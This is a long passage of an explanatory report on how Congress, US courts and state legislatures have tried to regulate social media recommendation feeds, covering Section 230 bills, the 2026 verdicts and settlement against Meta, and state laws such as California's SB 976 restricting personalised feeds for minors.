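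In testimony to the House, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2021) said that a platform can't know whether a post praising Hamas comes from a member of the group or from a private sympathiser, whose speech the Constitution protects. Under the Dangerous Algorithms Act, the platform would probably keep both kinds of post out of its recommendations. This is milder than deletion because the posts would stay online, but the difference is small on a service where most viewing comes from the feed.

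Volokh expected the Malicious Algorithms Act to lead platforms to recommend generic popular material, or videos from large media companies, which are less likely to defame anyone and rich enough to promise to cover the platform's losses. Axios' *Congress vs. "the algorithm"* (2021) quoted a critic named Greer, who also predicted that users would see more "sanitized" corporate content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thought the bill would entrench the largest companies and wanted a strong privacy law and more competition instead.

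Keller's other objection is constitutional. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books they had not read, because sellers would then stock only what they had inspected. In 2000 it held that a law burdening speech because of its content must meet the same strict test as a law banning it. A content-based rule that only limits the reach of speech must therefore meet that test too. Keller concluded that some versions of amplification law would be plainly unconstitutional and that others had a narrow path but needed far more work. In *One Law, Six Hurdles* (2021), Keller used the Dangerous Algorithms Act to illustrate such hurdles, but added that they did not make legislation impossible or necessarily unwise.

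The constitutional objection is strongest against proposals to punish the spread of lawful material, such as misinformation. It is weaker against the Dangerous Algorithms Act, which would only have exposed platforms to claims that existing statutes already allow against others. The Malicious Algorithms Act falls between the two, because its phrase "severe emotional injury" could cover much lawful speech.

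The sponsors replied that they were regulating the company's conduct, not users' speech. Eshoo, who had helped to negotiate the 1996 act, wrote that the law must protect what users say, but that its drafters could not have foreseen platforms that amplify and sort it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). Pallone told The Washington Times (2021) that designing personalised algorithms that promote harmful content was "a conscious choice". *Luján Introduces Legislation to Hold Tech Platforms Accountable*, in which the senator's office announced the Senate version of the Dangerous Algorithms Act, also described the bill as a narrow amendment. Malinowski said there that it would push companies to change engagement-based ranking.

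By 2025, supporters of the bills had begun answering critics by comparing feeds to other products. The *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025), from Senator Kelly's office, compares a feed to products whose makers are responsible for foreseeable harm from their design. Senator Curtis drew a comparison with pharmaceutical companies. The free-speech group FIRE responded that the First Amendment protects speech but not prescription drugs.

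Maya's case shows where the two sides disagree. It favours the sponsors in that her parents' complaint is about the feed, since no single video did the damage and no person chose to send her hundreds. But several hundred cooking videos would not have hurt her, so a court cannot explain what was wrong with the feed without considering what the videos were about, which favours Keller. The Algorithm Accountability Act tries to address this problem with a clause against enforcement based on viewpoint, but the clause binds only "the Commission", an agency to which the bill gives no enforcement role. The clause does not mention private plaintiffs, who would bring the cases.

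### The hearing of 1 December 2021

Both parties had plans by the time the House Energy and Commerce Committee's communications subcommittee met to discuss them. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the full committee's senior Republican, criticized the Malicious Algorithms Act for not defining "severe emotional injury". According to Roll Call's *Partisan bickering could doom efforts to regulate social media companies*, she said companies would censor posts rather than fight over them in court, and described the Democrats' path as one of "more censorship".

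Yet she and Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, had published a draft that also covered recommendations. It would have removed large platforms' immunity for amplifying content unless the user "knowingly and willfully selects an algorithm" to display it. Volokh couldn't tell what that would require. He argued that the clause would achieve nothing if one click on a button were enough, and that platforms wouldn't know how to comply if it weren't.

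Mike Doyle, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, cited the overlap as proof that both parties wanted reform. But the rest of the Republican draft took the opposite approach and would have narrowed (c)(2) so that states could forbid platforms to remove posts for their political views. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, whose members included Facebook, Google and TikTok, said the parties were "running in opposite directions". His members benefited from the stalemate, but the bills support his description.

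ProPublica's *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* lists 37 co-sponsors for the Dangerous Algorithms Act, all Democrats. LegiScan's *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* (2021) lists four sponsors for the Malicious Algorithms Act, also all Democrats. Both bills died in Doyle's subcommittee.

The partisan split doesn't fully explain why the Malicious Algorithms Act stalled in committee. Democrats had the House majority, and Pallone, who chaired the committee, and Doyle, who chaired the subcommittee, had both sponsored the bill. Democrats could have approved it in committee without Republican votes, but they didn't. Approval would have had little practical effect, because the bill would have needed at least ten Republican votes in the Senate. Malinowski then lost his seat in the November 2022 election, Doyle retired, and Republicans took control of the House.

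### Repeal after a fixed date

In May 2024 Pallone and McMorris Rodgers, who had been on opposite sides in 2021, published a joint draft bill that would have ended Section 230 on 31 December 2025. They hoped the deadline would force the companies to negotiate a replacement, after years of separate bills had failed to do so. The draft never came to a vote.

Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, revived the method in December 2025 with the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal the law two years after enactment. In 2026 a draft AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office included a repeal under the same title, alongside the Kids Online Safety Act. Senators held a hearing on Section 230 on 18 March 2026. By early December Congress had neither repealed nor replaced the law.

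People with opposite aims can support the same repeal. Durbin has spent years trying to let victims of child abuse sue platforms over what they leave up. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican with a repeal bill in the House, objects that the phrase "otherwise objectionable" lets companies remove whatever they dislike, and she would let them remove only unlawful material. The two would have to settle that difference before the deadline. Otherwise, platforms would return to the uncertain law of the early 1990s and have to defend their choices under the First Amendment case by case, which small services could least afford.

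### What Congress could agree on

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The House approved the bill by 409 votes to 2, and it became law less than a year after Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced it in June 2024.

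The Take It Down Act avoided nearly every difficulty described above. Almost nobody defends nonconsensual intimate images, so the parties did not have to agree about political speech. The duty to remove an image begins when a victim identifies it, so the law does not have to define amplification or require proof of what a feed caused. The FTC enforces the removal rule, so platforms did not face a new wave of private lawsuits. The act does not amend Section 230 or regulate ranking. Public Knowledge repeats the over-removal argument, objecting that the act has no safeguard against false requests and that the 48-hour limit will lead platforms to delete lawful satire and journalism without checking. That objection did not stop its passage, probably because the act covers such a narrow category of content.

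Measures that rely on lawsuits have moved more slowly, even on closely related subjects. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let people sue over AI-generated intimate images of themselves, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

The STOP CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Act, by Durbin and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, goes furthest towards platform liability. Durbin first introduced it in 2023, and a Senate committee approved it that year and again in 2025, but the full Senate did not vote on it either time. The bill would let victims sue a platform that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or aided child sexual exploitation, or hosted or distributed CSAM, and Section 230 would be no defence. Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it, so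 a victim would not have to prove that the company knew about a particular image. The 2025 version protected platforms that removed material within 48 hours of learning of it, except against claims that they had promoted or facilitated the abuse. Maya's parents could not sue under the bill, because self-harm videos are not sexual exploitation.

Opponents focus on encryption. Mullin (2026) argued in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote* that the bill threatens the privacy of everyone who uses encrypted messaging. A company that cannot read its users' messages cannot check them for abuse, so it might weaken its encryption to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Mullin also objected to passing the measure through a defence bill, which leaves little room for debate or amendment.

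The measure has a chance because it could pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. Hawley announced in July 2026 that the Senate's version would include his bill. It is in a proposed manager's amendment, a bundle of changes that the committee in charge offers together. The House version lacks it. According to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), the two chambers had not published their agreed text by 5 December, and Mullin expected a vote the following week.

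## Did the courts create the liability that Congress did not?

The courts have created some liability, but no court has made platforms generally liable for recommending harmful posts. The Supreme Court avoided the question in 2023, and lower courts disagree about it. Plaintiffs have had more success suing over features such as endless scrolling, which they describe as product defects. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, liable, and in August the company agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Both verdicts could still be overturned on appeal.

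### Is recommending a post the same as publishing it?

The publisher immunity in Section 230(c)(1) clearly covers storing a post and showing it to people who look for it. The dispute is over whether it also covers recommending a post to someone who never asked for it. One view is that recommending is part of publishing, as when a newspaper editor chooses which readers' letters to print and puts one at the top of the page. The other is that the recommendation is the platform's own conduct, in which the post's author had no part.

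The federal appeals court in New York took the publishing view in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel, and relatives of those who died, had sued Facebook under an anti-terrorism law. They alleged that its software had introduced Hamas's posts and supporters to the people most likely to sympathise. Two of the three judges held that publishers have always brought readers and material together, and that doing so with software is still publishing. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented on this point, arguing that when Facebook suggests a friend or a page, it adds its own message that the user will like it. He urged Congress to reconsider Section 230. The Dangerous Algorithms Act, introduced the following year, would have removed the immunity in a case like this one.

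The Supreme Court considered the question in 2023 but did not answer it. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015, sued over YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that platforms had aided the attackers by letting the group use their services. The justices unanimously rejected that claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding an attack means consciously taking part in it, and that the platforms' software had matched Islamic State's videos with likely viewers just as it matched all other content. The Gonzalez claim depended on the same law, so the court sent it back in a three-page opinion without interpreting Section 230.

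*Taamneh* also weakens the case for the Dangerous Algorithms Act. Under that bill, most terrorism victims would probably have overcome the Section 230 defense but still lost on the underlying claim.

In August 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed with *Force* in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, had died after copying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had put a video of it on her For You page. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides, and a few weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had described a platform's selection of other people's posts as the platform's own expression. The judges concluded that TikTok's recommendation was its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. They added that the answer might differ if Nylah had searched for the video.

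*Anderson* turned a First Amendment victory for the companies against them, but its reasoning has a gap. A newspaper's choice of letters is both its own expression and an act of publishing, and Section 230 protects publishing. If a platform lost its immunity whenever its selection expressed something, Section 230(c)(1) would cover little beyond storage and search. *Anderson* binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. In 2025 the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states reached the opposite result in a suit against Meta by the daughter of a man murdered by a white supremacist at a Charleston church in 2015.

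### The Buffalo ruling

In May 2022 a white gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, after absorbing racist conspiracy theories online. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, YouTube, Reddit and several other services, arguing that the companies had built products that hooked him and fed him extremist material.

A New York appeals court dismissed the suits in July 2025 by three votes to two. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the majority held recommending to be both publishing, which Section 230 protects, and an editorial decision, which the First Amendment protects. The majority itself called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favour. Together the holdings answer *Anderson*, because even if a recommendation is the platform's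 own speech, the platform may have a constitutional right to make it.

On 23 November 2026 New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, but for a different reason in the case of Meta, YouTube and Reddit. It held that the gunman's actions were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of the companies' platform designs. The three dissenters thought the families' case was strong enough to continue, and pointed to the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" (Peltz 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

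The ruling is narrower than its result suggests. The unsigned main opinion is less than 1,000 words long, and a footnote limits it to cases in which the addictive features allegedly harmed the killer and not the people suing. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, speculates that the court added the footnote to win Judge Caitlin Halligan's vote. She joined the majority on causation but agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged addictive design, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the claim. Halligan also doubted that the court's older test, which protects "traditional editorial functions", settles much about modern platforms.

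### Suing over the product instead of the posts

The design argument took shape in *Lemmon v. Snap*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 2021. Snapchat had a filter that let users put their current speed on a photo or video. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court ruled that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a product. Snap could have removed the filter without deleting or changing any messages.

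The same test gives less certain answers for the features of a social media feed.

| Feature | What the company could change | Would users' posts be affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | Wait for a tap before starting the next video | No |
| Endless scrolling | Add a stopping point | Hardly, though later posts take an extra step to reach |
| Notifications at night | Hold them until morning | Some would arrive later |
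| Personalised ranking | Choose different posts | Yes |

In autumn 2023, two California judges handling large groups of these suits reached different conclusions about which claims could proceed. In state court in Los Angeles, Carolyn Kuhl let the negligence claims proceed because the features could cause compulsive use whatever the posts contained. In federal court in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and accounts that were hard to delete, but ruled that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds, engagement-based ranking and the timing of notifications about users' posts.

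The companies' best reply is that nobody would scroll for hours through blank cards, so the content must be part of what keeps people scrolling. Halligan had a similar worry about the Buffalo complaints, which could be read as calling the platforms defective partly because of the racist material on them. Maya's parents would face the same problem. They could argue that autoplay and the lack of any limit kept her on the app until she was exhausted and depressed. But the most disturbing part of their story, the several hundred videos about self-harm, is the part that Section 230 is most likely to exclude.

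State governments can also sue a company for deceiving the public. Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's posts, so it offers little defence when the claim is about what a company said about its own safety.

On 10 August 2026 the appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A company that loses the Section 230 argument before a trial judge therefore cannot appeal until the case ends. The court left open whether Section 230 covers the claims themselves, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, put the number of suits that could go ahead at 2,400. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host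 User Speech*, objected that small services as well as large ones would have to pay for long cases that they should have won at the start.

### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

| Case | Claim | Outcome | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta (child safety) | Meta misled the public about the safety of its apps and harmed children | Jury found Meta liable on 24 March; judge added an order in August | $375 million, then $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |
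| Los Angeles, first trial | Addictive design harmed one young woman | Jury found Meta and YouTube liable on 25 March | $6 million | Both companies appealed in July |
| Four states v. Meta (Oakland) | Meta designed addictive features, hid the harm and collected young children's data | Settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week | $17 billion for 47 states | Proposed settlement |
| Los Angeles, second trial | Addictive design harmed two teenagers | All four companies settled by 2 November | No verdict | Over |
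| New Mexico v. Meta (privacy) | Meta misled Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech | Jury found 43,899,720 violations | $25 billion | Judge's order of 21 October |

The first New Mexico verdict rested on consumer protection law. The jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of Instagram and Facebook and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and harm to their mental health (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million penalty implies at least 75,000 violations. Prosecutors had sought more than five times that amount. In a second phase, a judge ruling without a jury found that Meta had contributed to the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico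 court*, 2026). He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and required warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026).

The Los Angeles trial tested the design theory itself. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, put 70% of the responsibility on Meta, and awarded $6 million in damages, half compensatory and half punitive. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

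Six million dollars is a small sum for Meta, but the case was a bellwether, one of a few that judges try early so that both sides can estimate what the rest are worth. If all 2,400 federal suits ended the same way, they would cost $14.4 billion. Many plaintiffs would win less or lose, but the figure helps to explain why the companies all settled before the second Los Angeles trial reached a verdict. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) and Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that TikTok and YouTube settled before the trial, Meta during jury selection, and Snap after the trial had begun.

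The $25 billion order is the largest sum a court has imposed in any of these cases, but it has little to do with recommender systems. At $5,000 each, the violations came to about $219 billion, which the judge cut by almost nine-tenths (Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The final amount is about $570 per violation. Penalties in such cases depend heavily on how a state counts violations and on what one judge considers proportionate.

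### Has litigation replaced legislation?

Meta's settlement with the states is the best evidence that the courts created the liability that Congress did not. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported that Meta would cap minors' daily use of Instagram and Facebook, stop push notifications during school hours, check ages, strengthen parental controls and limit the display of "like" counts. It would also use content controls against bullying and harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which covers much of the same ground, has been before Congress since 2022, but the states obtained these changes from the largest company without a new federal law.

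But the settlement binds only Meta, and it leaves out most of what the 2018 to 2021 proposals were meant to achieve. The measures Ortutay listed do not include a feed without profiling, publication of ranking weights or access for researchers, and they do almost nothing for adults. This is partly because plaintiffs suing over product design get past Section 230 most easily when their complaint has nothing to do with which posts people see, so they sue over notifications and time limits. Design suits have the most trouble reaching the ranking formula, which worried legislators most after Haugen's disclosures.

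Lawsuits are also slow. The Wall Street Journal published Instagram's research on teenage girls in 2021, the states sued in 2023, and the trial opened in August 2026. Only two of the thousands of individual suits had reached trial by November, and one ended without a verdict. The results are uneven too. Virginia's share of the settlement is $353 million, while New Mexico, with about a quarter of Virginia's population, won $942 million in its child safety case. The families of the people murdered in Buffalo have won nothing from the companies.

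Appeals could undo much of this. If California's appeals courts decide that endless scrolling is a way of publishing posts, or that the First Amendment protects it, the Los Angeles verdict would be overturned and many of the remaining suits would lose value. New Mexico's 90-hour cap is vulnerable because it limits how long teenagers can read and watch lawful material. The finding that Meta misled the public is more likely to survive, since it concerns the company's own statements. The settlement does not depend on either appeal, which is probably one reason the states accepted it. It also removed Meta's risk of a penalty that the company had put at up to $1.4 trillion in a court filing, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely or impossible.

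Raúl Torrez, the New Mexico attorney general who won both cases against Meta, does not regard lawsuits as a substitute for new laws. In August, after the $567 million order, he complained that decades-old statutes still limited his office's power to protect children online (Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026)).

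## How did the state laws on feeds fare under the First Amendment?

Courts blocked the laws that told platforms which posts to carry, but they have let California restrict personalised feeds for minors. The First Amendment stops governments from restricting or compelling speech, and in 2024 a majority of the Supreme Court said that a platform's choice of posts can be speech. The court left open whether that applies to a feed that only predicts what each user wants to see. California's law, which requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor such a feed, is in force while Meta, Google and TikTok appeal. New York's similar law is due to take effect on 25 January 2027.

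### The Texas and Florida laws of 2021

Florida and Texas passed their laws after Facebook, Twitter and other platforms suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021. Like most Republican bills on platforms in Congress, the laws were meant to protect conservative speech from removal.

Florida's law, signed in May 2021, set fines of up to $250,000 a day for banning a candidate for statewide office. It barred platforms from using ranking to promote or bury posts by or about candidates. Platforms also had to let every user opt out of algorithmic ranking and see posts in date order, much as John Thune's federal bill would have done. Texas followed in September with a law for platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. It forbade them to "censor" anyone because of a viewpoint, and it defined censoring to include making a post less visible. A platform that pushed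 down posts praising terrorists might have had to push down posts condemning them too.

NetChoice and another trade group sued before either law took effect. Trial judges blocked the main parts of both with preliminary injunctions, which stop enforcement while a case continues. In May 2022 the appeals court for Florida held that removing and ranking posts are editorial decisions, and it thought even the opt-out was probably unconstitutional. Four months later the appeals court for Texas disagreed and upheld that state's law, rejecting the idea that companies have a constitutional right to censor their users.

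### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided and left open

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, on 1 July 2024, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to set aside the appeals rulings on both laws, because neither lower court had properly analysed NetChoice's facial challenge. A facial challenge is a request to strike down a law altogether, instead of stopping its use against one company. In a free speech case, it succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The lower courts had mostly considered Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. They had not worked out whether the laws also covered services such as Gmail or Venmo, or whether applying them there would be constitutional.

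If a law covered two social media feeds and eight messaging and payment services, and applying it would violate the Constitution only for the feeds, a facial challenge would probably fail. Each of the two companies with feeds could still win a case about its own product, but such cases take longer and need evidence about how each company's software works.

Five justices also gave the lower courts guidance on the feeds. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A platform that removes, labels or demotes posts under its own standards makes a similar choice, and a state may not override that choice to get the balance of views it prefers. On this reasoning, Texas could not apply its rule to the News Feed. The injunctions stayed in place when the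 cases went back to the lower courts.

Kagan added in a footnote that the court was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour "without any regard to independent content standards". Most feeds respond to behaviour and also apply such standards. In the ranking formula described earlier, the penalty for a flagged post applies the company's standards, while the predicted chance of a like reflects the user's past behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform expresses anything when it shows people whatever its software predicts they will like. Legislators who wanted to regulate feeds could therefore argue that personalisation was different from moderation.

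### California's rule for minors

In September 2024, California enacted the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), which forbids platforms to give a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. The definition covers feeds, whether or not they are addictive, that select or order users' posts using information the user provided or other information associated with the user or the device. It excludes posts from accounts the user has expressly asked to see, as well as most search results and private messages.

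Even with a parent's consent, the personalised feed is limited to one hour a day unless the parent changes the setting. Parents can also make a non-personalised feed the default. So far the rule has applied only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor, but from January 2027 companies will have to check ages.

Under SB 976, the video app in the earlier example could not have used Maya's viewing history to send her several hundred videos about self-harm unless her parents had agreed to a personalised feed. She could still have searched for such videos, and the app could have shown her whatever was most popular with all users, since that ranking uses no information about her. Her parents could not have sued, because only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

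NetChoice challenged the law before it took effect. In December 2024 Judge Edward Davila, of the federal trial court in San Jose, blocked its limits on notifications at certain hours and its requirement that platforms publish how many minors use them, but he did not block the feed rule. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided in September 2025, the appeals court for the western states mostly agreed with him, but also blocked a requirement that platforms hide "like" counts from minors by default.

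The facial challenge to the feed rule failed under *Moody* because NetChoice had not shown that the rule's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. NetChoice also could not bring the claim on behalf of its individual members. Some feeds might express a platform's own message while others only reflect users' preferences, so each company would have to prove which kind it had. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits on 13 November 2025. *Moody*'s strict test for facial challenges is one of the main reasons California could enforce its law, even though the decision is usually remembered as a victory for the platforms.

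### Is a personalised feed speech?

Davila denied the three companies' motions for a preliminary injunction on 5 August 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Each company argued that its feed sends users a message, roughly that they will find these posts interesting. Davila answered that the companies choose only the goal of showing interesting posts, and that which posts appear depends on a prediction from the user's data. A user who sees a series of cat videos sees them because she has watched cat videos before, and the company's executives may have no opinion about cats. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

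Davila contrasted this with moderation. When Meta bans hate speech, people at the company have decided that hate speech is bad and written a rule for all users. Davila thought moderation could be separated from ranking because all three companies filter out banned posts before they rank the rest. SB 976 leaves moderation alone. He also rejected Meta's argument that *Moody* had already protected Facebook's feed. In his view, one moderation decision does not turn the whole feed into expression.

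This reasoning is weakest on the weights, which Facebook's staff chose. The company presented its 2018 change as a way to encourage conversation, which is a view about what a good feed should do. Davila held that choosing to maximise engagement is not in itself an expressive message, but a company could have a better case if it showed that its weights favoured certain kinds of post for reasons other than keeping people on the app. The companies would have to supply that evidence themselves, and they have had commercial reasons to keep their formulas secret.

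Calvert (2026) objected in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* that the ruling also harmed minors, who lose an efficient way to find lawful videos they enjoy. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, centred the Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument against the law on teenagers' own rights. Davila replied that SB 976 removes nothing and that teenagers can still search. That is a fair answer for someone who knows what she is looking for, but it is less convincing for a teenager who would never have thought to search for a subject, or for a new creator whom nobody follows yet.

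His view also conflicts with *Anderson v. TikTok*, which treated TikTok's recommendations as its own speech. If a personalised feed is not the platform's speech, states can regulate it more easily, but victims lose *Anderson*'s argument for getting past Section 230. The companies would therefore lose some legal protection under either view.

Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the feed rule during the appeal. According to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026), he found that the companies had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm. In November, Rijo reported in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (2026) that the appeal was still pending.

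California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1709, which bars platforms from using features it calls "psychologically exploitative" on children aged 15 and under from 1 January 2027. *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the same three companies sued on 4 November, arguing that parents should make these decisions. EPIC, which had filed a brief supporting California in the earlier case, noted in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that their First Amendment claims mostly repeated the ones Davila had rejected. A ban that parents cannot lift would still be harder to defend than a consent rule, because it leaves families less choice.

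### New York, Virginia and South Carolina

New York enacted the SAFE for Kids Act in June 2024, before *Moody* and California's law, but it could not take effect until the attorney general had written detailed rules. She published them on 28 July 2026. Like SB 976, the act exempts search results and posts from accounts a user follows. It also bars platforms from notifying minors about personalised feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's permission.

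The main difference is in how the New York law treats users of unknown age. Platforms must establish that a user is at least 18, or get a parent's consent, before offering a personalised feed. An adult who refuses an age check would therefore lose the feed. Platforms must offer a way to prove age without government identification. One age-checking company says it can scan a face or look up where an email address has been used before (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*).

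NetChoice sued on 23 November 2026, asking a federal court in Manhattan to block the rules. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) describes two main complaints, that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and that age checks burden adults' privacy. Davila's ruling does not bind a New York court, and it did not decide whether age checks are lawful, because California's requirement had not yet begun. The privacy complaint is therefore new, and probably the more serious of the two.

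Virginia's SB 854 has done worse. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and a federal judge blocked it on 27 February. It began as a bill to prohibit addictive feeds, and Digital Policy Alert's *Preliminary injunction enjoined Amendments to Consumer Data Protection Act* (2026) still lists such a ban among its provisions. But other summaries, including Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), describe only a time limit. The law requires platforms to determine which users are under 16 and limit them to one hour a day on each service unless a parent changes the setting.

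California also has a one-hour default, but it applies only to the personalised feed. In Virginia, a 15-year-old would use up her hour reading posts from friends or following the news, then lose access to all of it. Virginia's law therefore limits reading lawful speech, regardless of how that speech was selected. On 24 August a divided appeals court refused to let Virginia enforce the law during its appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). The court heard arguments on 28 October. Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits* reported that one judge spoke of the law's "big brother atmosphere" and suggested that he would keep it blocked.

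South Carolina took a broader approach. Its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which took effect on 5 February 2026, requires online services that minors are likely to use to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as compulsive use, severe anxiety and self-harm. This resembles the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act. DLA Piper's *South Carolina enacts Age-Appropriate Design Code Act amid emerging legal challenges* (2026) lists many other, more specific duties. Services must let minors opt out of personalised recommendations and must set every safeguard to its most protective level by default. Independent auditors must prepare a public report each year on the service's design, algorithms and handling of risks. Officers and employees can be personally liable for wilful misconduct.

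NetChoice sued four days after the governor signed the act, arguing that a duty to prevent emotional harm regulates what posts contain. The drafters seem to have expected a Section 230 challenge, since the act covers only harms for which Section 230 permits liability. That limit protects the act against one objection, but it may also leave the duty of care with little effect in cases about recommended posts. NetChoice asked for an injunction in March, but no court had granted one by the summer.

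Courts have recently become more willing to accept laws about children's access to social media. In October 2026 the appeals court for Florida and Georgia let Florida enforce limits on children's accounts and rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law on under-16s (Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* and Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026)). Those laws regulate who may open an account, not how feeds are ranked, so the rulings are only indirect evidence of how courts would treat laws on feeds.

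### Can a state make platforms publish information?

The First Amendment also protects against compelled speech, which includes requiring a company to publish a report. Under an exception for commercial disclosures set out in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require businesses to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Other compelled statements usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that it has a compelling reason and that a narrower law would not work.

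California's AB 587, signed in September 2022, required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. The reports had to state whether and how the company defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to describe how the company enforced its rules on these subjects and how many posts it had flagged and acted on. X Corp., the owner of the former Twitter, sued in September 2023. A trial judge accepted the reports as factual commercial disclosures and refused to block the requirement.

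The appeals court for the western states reversed that decision in September 2024 in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It found that the lenient test did not apply because the reports were not advertisements and proposed no sale. The court also thought California was making companies state opinions, not just facts, on some of the most disputed subjects in politics. A company can count the posts it has removed without taking sides, but it must decide what racism is before it can report how many were racist. The judges suggested narrower alternatives, such as having companies publish samples of removed posts without explaining the removals. In February 2025 the state settled, agreeing not to enforce the reporting duties on those subjects and to pay about $345,000 of X's legal fees. The duty to publish terms of service survived.

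A disclosure law can be blocked even if it avoids controversial subjects. SB 976 would have required platforms to publish the number of minors using them, an ordinary statistic, but Davila also blocked that requirement because he could not see how publishing the figure would reduce the harm to children. Warning requirements have been challenged too. A Colorado law would have required pop-up messages to minors about social media use every 30 minutes, but a judge blocked it in November 2025. Mion (2026) reported in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* that NetChoice sued over New York's warning labels a year later.

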